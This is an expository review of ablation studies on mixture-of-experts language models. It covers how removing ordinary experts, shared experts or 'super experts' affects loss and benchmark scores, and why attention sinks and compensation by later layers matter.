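A double dissociation needs another patient with the reverse pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

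*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that difficulty alone can't explain a double dissociation. Suppose that scores in arithmetic and French both depend on one quantity, such as the model's overall quality, and that neither score falls when quality rises. In the invented table, arithmetic is worse after losing B than after losing C, so quality must be lower after losing B. But French is better after losing B, so quality must also be higher. Both can't be true, so the scores must depend on at least two quantities. The general damage in the maths example therefore can't produce this crossed pattern.

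A double dissociation doesn't prove that a brain or model has separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which damage to small neural networks without separate modules still produced double dissociations. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes the same objection to inferring modules in the brain.

A crossed pattern doesn't prove containment either. If removing one expert lowered the arithmetic score by 12 points and the French score by 5, and removing another lowered them by 4 and 9, the pattern would be crossed even though each removal harmed both tasks. Containment also requires the losses on unrelated tasks to be close to zero.

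Experiments on models can be much better controlled than studies of patients. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) lists age, education, the size and cause of the injury, and the testing conditions among the factors that can distort comparisons between patients. A researcher can test the same mixture-of-experts model before and after the damage, choose exactly which expert to remove, and put it back before removing the next one.

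## How much harm does the loss of one ordinary expert do?

Losing one ordinary expert usually does little measurable harm. Most predictions barely change, though a few get much worse. The next section covers a handful of exceptional experts that behave very differently.

### Do usage statistics show which experts matter?

Engineers who rank experts by usage before pruning assume that a busier expert does more important work. Engmann and colleagues tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using four statistics for each expert:

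- how often the router chooses it
- the average size of its output
- its average gate weight when chosen
- how much its activations vary

The researchers tested five layers per model, ranging from the first layer with experts to the last, which gave 60 combinations of model, statistic and layer. For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. At each position, they used the statistic to rank the experts that the router had chosen. They zeroed the highest-ranked expert and recorded the change in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic is a good guide to harm, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should reliably do more harm than zeroing the lowest-ranked one.

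None of the four statistics passed this test. Engmann and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. All 60 values were below 0.23, and for each statistic the sign changed from layer to layer. The variation in activations in Qwen's last layer came closest to a positive result, with a d of 0.222. It passed the main significance test but failed a rank-based test that is less sensitive to extreme values.

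To check that its method could detect an effect, the audit repeated it with the gate weight each expert received for that token. In OLMoE's last layer this gave a d of 0.231 (p = 0.0013), which the audit takes as evidence that 200 positions were enough. But 0.231 is hardly larger than the 0.222 it dismissed as noise. This check's p-value on the rank-based test, 0.019, also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. Each estimate of d has a margin of about ±0.14, so the audit rules out large effects but not small ones.

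The result makes containment harder to test, because records of the router's choices are the obvious way to predict what depends on an expert.

### Removing up to seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from a single layer of OLMoE, whose layers run from 0 to 15. At each of 500 positions, they zeroed the chosen expert with the highest gate weight, then the top two, and so on up to seven of the eight chosen experts. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats.

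| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats (a 9 percent rise in perplexity). In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats (54 percent in perplexity). Layers 10 to 14 were not tested, so the larger increases could begin anywhere between layers 9 and 15.

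These averages combine very uneven effects across positions. With seven experts gone, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer. But in the last layer, loss rose by at least 2.633 nats at the worst-hit 5 percent of positions, cutting the probability of the actual next token to about a fourteenth of its former value or less. In the other layers, the cutoff for the worst-hit 5 percent was at most 0.709 nats, a rise that roughly halves the probability.

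The table's figures for one removed expert can be used to roughly estimate the harm from a permanently missing one. If a layer uses its experts evenly, each OLMoE expert processes one token in eight. A rise of 0.009 to 0.082 nats on those tokens averages to about 0.001 to 0.010 nats over a whole text, which raises perplexity by 0.1 to 1 percent. The true figure could be lower, because a given expert often has a smaller gate weight than the top one. It could also be higher, because the audit did not count harm that attention would have carried to later tokens. This omission makes the early layers look safer than they are. No attention follows the last layer's experts, so the measurement there includes all the harm to the text being read.

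The audit has other limits. It used only Wikipedia text, which contains little code or mathematics, and it did not test the shared experts in Qwen and DeepSeek. All three models have many small experts. Mixtral, which has only eight experts and uses two for each token, may be less tolerant of losing one.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether removing one expert harms a model's predictions on a particular subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they removed an expert that often processes words about religion and ran the model on 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, but the 95 percent interval for this difference ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. A similar test on clock times had little chance of showing harm, because the intact model gave the right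 kind of answer a probability of 99.98 percent. The researchers call the results inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

### Choosing experts at random

In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) disrupted one whole layer at a time by replacing its learned router with a random choice of experts. They did this for each layer in the deeper half of the model and averaged the results. Accuracy on five tests of science knowledge and common sense fell from 67.9 to 66.3 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 54.2 to 53.0 percent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 73.0 to 72.1 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

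These losses are small for such a large disturbance. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so a random set of eight contains an average of only 0.5 experts that the router would have chosen (8 × 8/128). Nearly every token passed through the wrong experts in that layer, yet accuracy fell by only one point. An average over layers could still hide one sensitive layer, and these tests don't require long chains of reasoning, where small errors add up.

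### Specialized experts are harder to replace

If experts are interchangeable, removing one does little harm, but the model also gains little from having a router choose among them. Training that makes the experts more distinct should therefore improve the model and make the loss of any one expert more harmful.

In the 2024 *DeepSeekMoE* paper, Dai and colleagues compared their model with a version of GShard, an older Google design, that had the same loss on the Pile, a large text collection. GShard used 2 of 16 large experts for each token, while DeepSeekMoE used 7 of 63 small ones plus a shared expert. When they masked the highest-scoring experts for each token, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more than GShard's, which they took as a sign that each DeepSeekMoE expert was "more irreplaceable".

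Huang and colleagues found a similar difference when they tried random routing on small models they had trained. In a standard model, each layer has its own experts from the start. In their UniPool method, all layers start by choosing from one common pool. One version later assigns each expert permanently to a single layer, while the other keeps the common pool throughout. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests for models with about 470 million active parameters.

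| Model | Learned router | Random choice in one layer | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.1 | 43.8 | 1.3 |
| UniPool, experts assigned to layers | 47.1 | 43.8 | 3.3 |
| UniPool, common pool kept | 47.2 | 43.1 | 4.1 |

The UniPool models started about two points ahead of the standard model. With random routing in one layer, they did about the same as the standard model or slightly worse, so their whole advantage depended on tokens reaching the right experts. Huang and colleagues describe the probe as a test of sensitivity. It doesn't prove that specialization caused UniPool's larger drops.

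Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained matching small models with and without shared experts. Without shared experts, random routing in one layer did more harm at each later stage of training, as the routing became more specialized. With them, it did much less harm in the early and middle layers, because the shared experts supplied most of the layer's output. Zeroing a single expert chosen by the router also raised perplexity far less than zeroing a shared one. Since shared experts seem to make a model more tolerant of bad routing, DeepSeekMoE's extra sensitivity may come from its smaller, more distinct experts.

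In a model whose router chooses experts by similarity, blocking one expert can do noticeable harm. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that blocking an expert linked to time lowered the probability of the relevant words by 33.7 percent, and blocking one linked to places lowered it by 23.2 percent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the prompts may not have used that expert. The comparison also used only prompts from the relevant category, so it can't show whether performance on other kinds of prompts suffered.

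Experts within one model can differ just as much. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimated how much each expert in a model contributed to solving school maths problems. Removing the expert that contributed least raised accuracy slightly above the original 65 percent. Removing one that contributed a lot lowered accuracy about as much as removing the 70 that contributed least.

### Why models tolerate the loss

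Most gate weights are small, which is one reason the loss of an ordinary expert may do little harm. In OLMoE, according to Athmaram and colleagues, the eight gate weights for a token total only about 0.4, or 0.05 each on average. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they total one, so an equal share is 0.125, although the top expert typically gets about 0.42. To test how much the weight matters, the researchers forced experts linked to religion into the chosen set on neutral prompts. When they set the weight at 0.42, before the model rescaled the total to one, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as normal. At 0.125 the effect disappeared. Removing an expert with an ordinary share should therefore change the output less than removing the top one.

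A small gate weight doesn't fully explain why models tolerate the loss of an expert. Engmann and colleagues found that zeroing one expert displaced the residual stream by an average of 0.0041 in OLMoE's first layer and 0.1697 in its last, about 41 times as far. Displacement grew by a similar factor in Qwen1.5-MoE, but gate weight predicted harm in OLMoE's last layer and not in Qwen1.5-MoE's. The harm must also depend on how the rest of the model uses the altered vector.

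Overlap between experts is another reason that losing one may do little harm. Huang and colleagues cite work that sent tokens to the most similar expert in the same layer and preserved accuracy in all three large models tested. Experts may also overlap in the facts they store. When Bandarkar and colleagues masked the experts they had linked to a question in GLM-4.5-Air, the model lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Masking was much less effective at removing answers that the intact model could give in more than 80 percent of languages. They tentatively suggest that such knowledge is more robust to losing experts.

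Sharma and colleagues propose that overlap between experts protects layers where no expert dominates. In the first layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the most-used expert had a top gate weight of only 0.088. Routing was most decisive in the middle layers and spread out again in the late ones. The late spread fits their finding that masking experts did less harm in late layers than in early ones, but Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE's last layer was the least tolerant of those they tested. The methods may explain the difference, since Sharma and colleagues masked experts with low magnitudes, while Engmann and colleagues zeroed the ones with the highest gate weights.

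For most tokens, OLMoE either needed little from the experts in an early layer or made up for their loss elsewhere. Overlap between experts in the same layer can't explain this tolerance, because zeroing an expert doesn't bring in a substitute, and with seven zeroed, only the expert with the lowest gate weight remained.

### Later layers that compensate

A well-studied case of self-repair involves the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) of GPT-2 small, an older dense model. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads that help supply the name. Mary's lead over John in the model's scores fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times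 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter who removed only the main heads would therefore greatly underestimate their importance, and could make the same mistake when removing a single expert.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" components work by a simpler mechanism than switching on when another component fails. They had four dense models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Many later components already counteracted those neurons in the intact model. As the researchers weakened the neurons' signal step by step, this counteraction weakened in proportion, which partly made up for the loss. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 showed no reliable response.

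The response was proportional only while the neurons stayed within their normal range, and it levelled off beyond that. If experts work similarly, later layers could make up for a missing expert but not for a corrupted one with enormous outputs.

Whole layers can also compensate. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. When the researchers removed the previous layer's output, the next layer instead added something in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. This could help explain OLMoE's pattern, because no later layer can make up for experts lost from the final layer.

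The evidence that later layers compensate for a lost expert is indirect. Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, Ahmad and colleagues tested dense models, and Patrawala and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether their finding holds for mixture-of-experts models. A direct test would zero an expert while holding the later layers at their original outputs. If this did more harm than ordinary zeroing, that would imply that the later layers normally compensate.

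### Redundancy and isolation

When a model barely changes after losing an expert, the experiments show that the expert is redundant, meaning the model can do without its output. They don't show that the expert is isolated, like a separate service whose bad outputs couldn't harm the rest of the model.

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows the difference between redundancy and isolation. The three copies of the program that updated DynamoDB's directory were redundant, but they weren't isolated, because one slow copy could damage the directory they all shared.

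All experts add their outputs to one residual stream. Zeroing an expert in OLMoE's first layer changes the stream by about 0.004 on average. If a fault instead made that expert's output a thousand times as large, it would add an error of about 4, and nothing in the layer would block it.

Self-repair depends on experts not being isolated from later layers. Those layers can respond to a missing expert only because its absence changes the vector they receive, and a corrupted expert's errors reach them through the same vector.

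These experiments also provide little evidence about which tasks are affected. The audit measured loss on general text, without separating it by task. Huang and colleagues report each test separately, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B random routing lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.1 points on all five. The harm was small but general, as one would expect after disturbing every expert in a layer. For single experts, researchers can test containment only where losing an expert does measurable harm.

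## Can the loss of one expert damage every task?

In some models, it can. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that several large mixture-of-experts models rely on a few "super experts" whose removal lowers the score on every task tested. Mixtral has one and Qwen3-30B-A3B has three. Removing randomly chosen experts from the same models has almost no effect.

### Finding super experts

A super expert stands out by the size of its output. Su and colleagues ran sample text through each model and noted the largest number, ignoring its sign, that each expert ever produced in its output vector. They took this measurement before the gate weight scales the output. An expert counts as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

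1. Its largest number is above the 99.5th percentile for all the experts in the model.
2. Its largest number is more than a tenth of the highest one in the model.
3. It sits in one of the layers where extreme values build up in the residual stream.

| Model | Experts counted | Super experts | Highest output | Cutoff (a tenth of the highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 744 | 74.4 |
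| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 616 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 1,782 | 2 | 1,424 | 142.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 256 | 1 | 5,600 | 560 |

The gap between super experts and the rest is usually wide. In Qwen3, the third super expert's output reached 430, while the next expert's reached only 63.5. For every model in the table except DeepSeek-R1, Su and colleagues tried percentiles from 95 to 99.9 and cutoffs as low as 7 percent of the maximum, and the number of super experts never changed. The gap is less clear in DeepSeek-R1, whose tenth-largest output was 67.0, barely above the cutoff. The table's total number of experts for DeepSeek-R1 also looks slightly too high. It equals 61 layers of 257 experts, but *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) lists only 58 layers with experts, which would make the total 14,906.

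The third condition matters because a large output alone doesn't make an expert important. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values. Removing three of them from Qwen3's last layer raised perplexity from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the three super experts raised it to 59.86.

### Damage on every task

Su and colleagues measured the damage by skipping the super experts whenever the router chose them, which amounts to zeroing them. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after, with the Mixtral column showing the effect of losing a single expert.

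| Task | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 removed) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (2 removed) | Mixtral 8x7B (1 removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 79.50 → 76.05 | 78.37 → 54.92 | 84.26 → 64.44 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 52.65 → 46.08 | 46.59 → 29.27 | 56.57 → 36.01 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 34.20 → 29.80 | 34.60 → 21.00 | 35.60 → 20.60 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88.72 → 70.73 | 79.79 → 68.62 | 85.02 → 75.66 |
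| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 77.82 → 56.03 | 55.03 → 41.77 | 67.83 → 42.47 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 59.63 → 39.31 | 58.75 → 43.72 | 64.89 → 50.60 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.33 → 72.52 | 80.30 → 68.28 | 82.48 → 73.12 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.56 → 62.12 | 71.19 → 57.70 | 76.56 → 57.22 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 89.61 → 42.38 | 37.83 → 9.78 | 57.32 → 24.34 |
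| **Average** | 70.22 → 55.00 | 60.27 → 43.90 | 67.84 → 49.38 |

All 27 scores fell. Removing one expert cut Mixtral's average score by 27 percent. Removing the same number of random experts changed no model's average by more than 0.16 points, whether they came from the whole model or only from the same layers as the super experts.

Some of these losses are worse than they look, because a model can score points by guessing. WinoGrande offers two answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. When Mixtral fell from 76.56 to 57.22, it lost a quarter of its score but almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

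The harm is uneven, especially in Qwen3, which lost 47 points on GSM8K and only 3 on ARC-easy. Su and colleagues stress the damage to mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K is also the only one of the nine tasks that requires the model to write out a solution instead of choosing among given answers. The length of the answer may therefore matter more than the subject.

Their tests of reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, fit that explanation. In reasoning mode, Qwen3's average score on five harder tests fell from 69.37 to 4.02 when it lost the same three experts. DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 75.64 to 1.81 when it lost its ten. Both models scored zero on programming and on the AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.05 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it mostly failed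 to produce a usable answer. In nearly every test on mathematics problems, both models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

Despite this collapse, DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, an increase of 0.44 nats in loss. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote, so a bad prediction doesn't change the words that follow, but when the model writes its own answer, each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. The small average losses that Engmann and colleagues measured for ordinary experts in OLMoE therefore don't rule out greater harm to long answers.

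### How the damage reaches every layer

The harm spreads through a single token, usually the first one in the text. In Qwen3 it happens in five steps.

1. **The router sends the first token to the super experts.** Its scores for these experts are exceptionally high on that token. For other tokens, the scores are more even across experts.
2. **Each super expert produces an extreme number.** Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how this happens in Llama 2 7B, a dense model. Its feed-forward network multiplies two projections of its input together. In the layers that produce extreme values, certain pairs of projections point in almost the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with that direction. Doubling the alignment makes the output four times as large. In Qwen3, Su and colleagues traced the extreme output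 to one unusual weight in each super expert. All three weights feed the same position in the residual stream, number 940 of 2,048.
3. **The layer adds the number to the residual stream.** The result is a massive activation, a value that can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others around it. Qwen3 builds it up over layers 1, 2 and 3. The residual stream then carries it through nearly all the remaining layers. In the dense models that Sun and colleagues studied, one or a few late blocks cancel it by adding a number of similar size and opposite sign.
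4. **Normalization makes the token's vector almost constant.** Each normalization step rescales the vector to a fixed length, so one extreme number shrinks all the others.
5. **Later layers use the token as an attention sink.** An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although its content has little to do with the text being processed.

The fourth step follows from simple arithmetic. With d numbers in the vector h, and leaving out a learned scale, the usual formula is

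normalized vector = √d × h / (length of h)

Suppose all 2,048 numbers in a vector have size 1. The vector's length is √2,048, or about 45, so normalization changes nothing. If one number rises to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,001. Normalization then shrinks the other 2,047 numbers from 1 to about 0.045 and the large one to about 45. Almost nothing remains of what distinguished this token from others. Sun and colleagues describe the result as an implicit parameter of the model, because later layers receive nearly the same vector regardless of the text.

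An attention sink is useful because the weights in each attention head must total one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. According to earlier research that Su and colleagues summarize, models learn to put the weight in such cases on a token from which the head copies very little, so the head barely changes the residual stream.

Removing the super experts undoes this arrangement. When all three were removed from Qwen3, the massive activations disappeared completely, so no other expert or layer made up for the loss. In the layers that followed, the first token lost roughly 90 percent or more of the attention it received. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* that nearly all of this attention moved to the rest of the text. Heads that normally add almost nothing then presumably mixed in information from unrelated tokens in layer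 after layer.

To test the link between the extreme value and the sink more directly, Aleksandrov and colleagues left Qwen3's expert 68 in place and removed only the output position that carries the value, on the first three tokens of each text. The sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 on. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect.

Answer quality depends strongly on the sink in Qwen3 but less so elsewhere. *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) describes a test on 200 questions per model that hid a sink token from the end of the prompt and from the answer. Loss on the answer rose by 40.6 nats in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 1.1 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and hiding a random token had no effect. Since DeepSeek-V2-Lite also does badly without its super experts, those experts may matter for reasons other than the sink.

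Su and colleagues suggest that models without super experts also lose the ability to tell where a text should end, which would explain the endless repetition. The evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model, where the internal features most closely tied to the unusual weights respond to the end-of-text marker. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one example DeepSeek-R1's answer broke down into ungrammatical fragments before becoming a string of "the".

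### The same experts for every subject

Su and colleagues looked for super experts using English web pages, Wikipedia articles, Chinese exam questions, maths problems, computer code, legal documents and medical conversations, and found the same ones each time. This suggests that super experts don't specialize in a subject. The experts with extreme outputs in Qwen3's final layer did vary with the text, which is another sign that their function differs from that of super experts.

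Later training doesn't change which experts are super experts either. Four published versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to the one trained for reasoning, have the same three. The super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral also stayed the same when developers turned the base models into chat models.

The reason is probably that super experts respond to a token's position in the text rather than its subject. In all 232 chat-formatted inputs that Aleksandrov and colleagues checked, whatever the content, Qwen3's super experts produced their largest outputs on the second token, which names the speaker's role. A fault in a super expert becomes active at the start of every conversation, unlike a fault in an ordinary expert.

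### Repeat tests in 2026

Two research groups confirmed the main findings in 2026 and added evidence about how much single experts matter.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found the same two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When they masked both, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks was 57.97 percent, compared with 66.83 percent when they masked two random experts from the same layers. Masking only expert 54 of layer 3 gave 62.07 percent, compared with 67.24 percent for its random control, while perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. Masking the two super experts did more harm than masking 832 others, half of the model's experts, which lowered accuracy by about 6 points when they were chosen with a good selection method.

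The 9-point drop is smaller than the 16-point drop Su and colleagues measured for the same two experts. Masking, unlike zeroing, replaces the removed experts with others, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups also used different sets of tasks, and only Su and colleagues included GSM8K.

Aleksandrov and colleagues had Qwen3 label online comments and scored its performance from 0 to 1. When they zeroed the three super experts, the original model's answers became unreadable and it scored 0.328, the same as if it had given no labels.

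They also adapted the model to the task by adding trained vectors to its input, then masked the least-used half of the experts in every layer, 3,072 in total. In one adapted version, this removed two of the three super experts and made every answer unreadable. When they masked the same number of experts but spared the super experts, that version scored 0.803, compared with 0.816 with no experts masked.

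The unadapted model, however, kept giving readable answers with the same two super experts and half of the other experts masked. It failed only when the mask also removed the third super expert. So the evidence that losing one expert can damage every task comes from Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Qwen3 has so far collapsed only after losing at least two experts.

Some models have no super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in Moonlight, which has the same number of experts per layer as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's residual stream is about a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so the usual test for massive activations can't detect any. A version of the test adjusted for scale identified one expert, but masking it lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, which is within chance variation. OLMoE therefore appears to lack the experts whose loss would do the most damage, which bears on the tolerance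 that Engmann and colleagues measured in it.

### Shared experts

A shared expert processes every token, so its loss should harm every task. DeepSeek's researchers tested this in 2024 on a small DeepSeekMoE model with one shared expert and 63 others. They switched off the shared expert and had the router choose eight experts for each token instead of seven, which kept computation the same. Loss on the Pile rose from 1.808 to 2.414 nats, multiplying perplexity by 1.83. A dense model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same text, had a much lower loss of 2.060.

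The damage came from removing an expert that the rest of the model had learned to rely on. A model trained without a shared expert can still work well. A GShard model of the same total size, trained without one, reached a loss of 1.867. DeepSeek's researchers also trained models with one, two and four shared experts, and the models' losses differed by no more than 0.005 nats.

Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts, in layers 8, 14, 22, 33 and 35, are also shared experts. The model's near-total collapse therefore followed the removal of both kinds of expert, and Su and colleagues did not report separate scores for each. Randomly removing ordinary experts is also a weak control for removing a shared expert, because a shared expert processes far more tokens.

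### Designs that reduce the dependence

If a model relies on super experts because its attention heads need a sink, giving the heads another place to put unused attention should make the super experts less important. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does this by giving every attention head a learned option to attend to no token at all.

Aleksandrov and colleagues found two super experts in gpt-oss-20b, with outputs as high as 54,272. Removing both did no measurable harm to the unadapted model's labelling of comments, which scored 0.63 before and 0.66 after on slightly different samples. In the layers where the first token mattered most, the share of attention it received fell from 12.5 to 1.1 percent, and nearly half of the lost attention went to the "no token" option. The result fits the explanation well, but it comes from one task, and gpt-oss-20b differs from Qwen3 in many other ways. The accuracy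 of one adapted version of gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.784 to 0.726.

Other designs reduce attention sinks or massive activations during training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes Softpick, a replacement for the softmax in attention that eliminates both, and LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model trained with penalties against both. Sinks and massive activations don't always disappear together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which adding a gate to attention cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, while attention to sinks fell by only 17 percent, which was within the variation between training runs.

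Sun and colleagues conclude that a model with suitable design and training can do without either one and still predict text equally well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) seems to disagree, since removing sinks completely made performance worse in its tests, while weakening them moderately made it better. The two results may be compatible if a model trained with sinks learns to depend on them, since a model that never had any might not need them.

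Aleksandrov and colleagues found one case in which further training accidentally removed the dependence. They adapted Qwen3 by adding trained vectors to every attention layer, and in one version this reduced all three super experts' outputs to below 1. That version scored 0.807 with the super experts and 0.803 without them. But it had become much worse at general text, with a perplexity of 275 on Wikipedia text, compared with 6.97 for the original model. Two more training runs with the same settings kept all three super experts.

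### An undeclared dependency

Separate services can have a similar weakness, as the DynamoDB failure showed. But a company can look up which services call a database, and the formula for a mixture-of-experts layer similarly shows that the layer depends on a shared expert.

A super expert can't be identified from the model's design, because it has the same size and structure as its neighbours and acquires its role during training. It can't be reliably identified from the router's choices either. Qwen3's router sends its super experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as an even split would, so ranking experts by usage can put them among the first to be pruned. Most tokens that depend on a super expert never pass through it. They receive its effect by attending to the first token, often dozens of layers later.

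The closest parallel in the AWS outage is that Redshift relied worldwide on one region's identity service. That failure also exposed a dependency the design was not supposed to have.

Engineers can look for super experts before anything fails. Aleksandrov and colleagues found them using only 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. An operator could then keep spare copies of those experts or check their outputs. But the method finds only experts with extreme outputs. Ali and colleagues identified a group of experts in OLMoE that the model needed for exam questions, even though their outputs were of ordinary size.

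## Does removing the experts a task relies on harm only that task?

Most experiments remove the experts or neurons that a task relies on and then retest only that task, so they don't show whether other tasks are harmed. The few that also test other tasks suggest that the harm can stay fairly local when the removed parts are small and carefully chosen. Removing all the experts that matter most to one subject would probably harm other subjects too, because the model also uses those experts a good deal for other subjects.

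### Blocking the experts behind one kind of fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral on 12 kinds of knowledge, such as a country's capital or a word's first letter. For each kind, they found the 100 neurons that most raised the probability of the right answer. A neuron is a unit inside an expert that adds a fixed vector to the expert's output, scaled by a number that depends on the token. The researchers ranked the experts by how many of these neurons each contained, then blocked the top one, the top five and the top ten.

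They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, and the final score is the average over all questions. Losing first place lowers a question's score much more than later drops do. Falling from first to second lowers it by 0.5, while falling from tenth to hundredth lowers it by 0.09. The score doesn't change if the right answer's probability drops from 90 to 40 percent but the answer stays in first place.

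The table shows scores before and after blocking ten experts.

| Task | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
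| Category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the score on capitals fell by 0.31 and the score on birthplaces by only 0.04. Li and colleagues conclude that geography depends on a few specialized experts that the model can't replace, and give expert 48 in layer 21 as an example. Their figures don't support that example, because the model still scored 0.68 on capitals after they blocked the first five experts, including expert 48. Nearly all of the drop came when they blocked the next five, which ranked lower.

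Qwen1.5-MoE may have held up well on most other tasks because of its shared experts. About three quarters of its 100 most important neurons were in shared experts, which the researchers did not block.

In the paper's results table, OLMoE's score on capitals falls from 1.00 to 0.76, a drop of 24 percent. The abstract reports a 76 percent drop, but that figure appears to be the score that remained. It would suggest that OLMoE is far more fragile than Qwen1.5-MoE, yet OLMoE lost less on capitals than Qwen1.5-MoE, whose score fell by 44 percent. OLMoE did lose much more on languages, birthplaces and first letters, so the broader claim that it tolerates blocking less well still has some support.

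These results do not test containment, because Li and colleagues tested each removal only on the task the ten experts were chosen for. They did not, for example, ask about birthplaces with the experts chosen for capitals removed. Their results table also has no scores for removing ten random experts, so some of the drop on capitals could come from losing any ten experts in the later layers.

### Why one expert per layer is not enough

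Li and colleagues also ran the models with fewer experts per token in every layer and measured how often the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. For OLMoE, it was among them 83 percent of the time with the usual eight experts, 81 percent with three, and between 15 and 19 percent with one.

In their audit, Engmann and colleagues left OLMoE with one of its eight chosen experts and saw little change in most layers, which seems to conflict with that collapse. But they did this in only one layer at a time. The other 15 layers still added their full output, and the later ones could partly make up for what was missing. When every layer has only one expert, each layer after the first receives a vector that earlier layers have already altered. Its router may then choose a different expert, and no intact layer remains to compensate.

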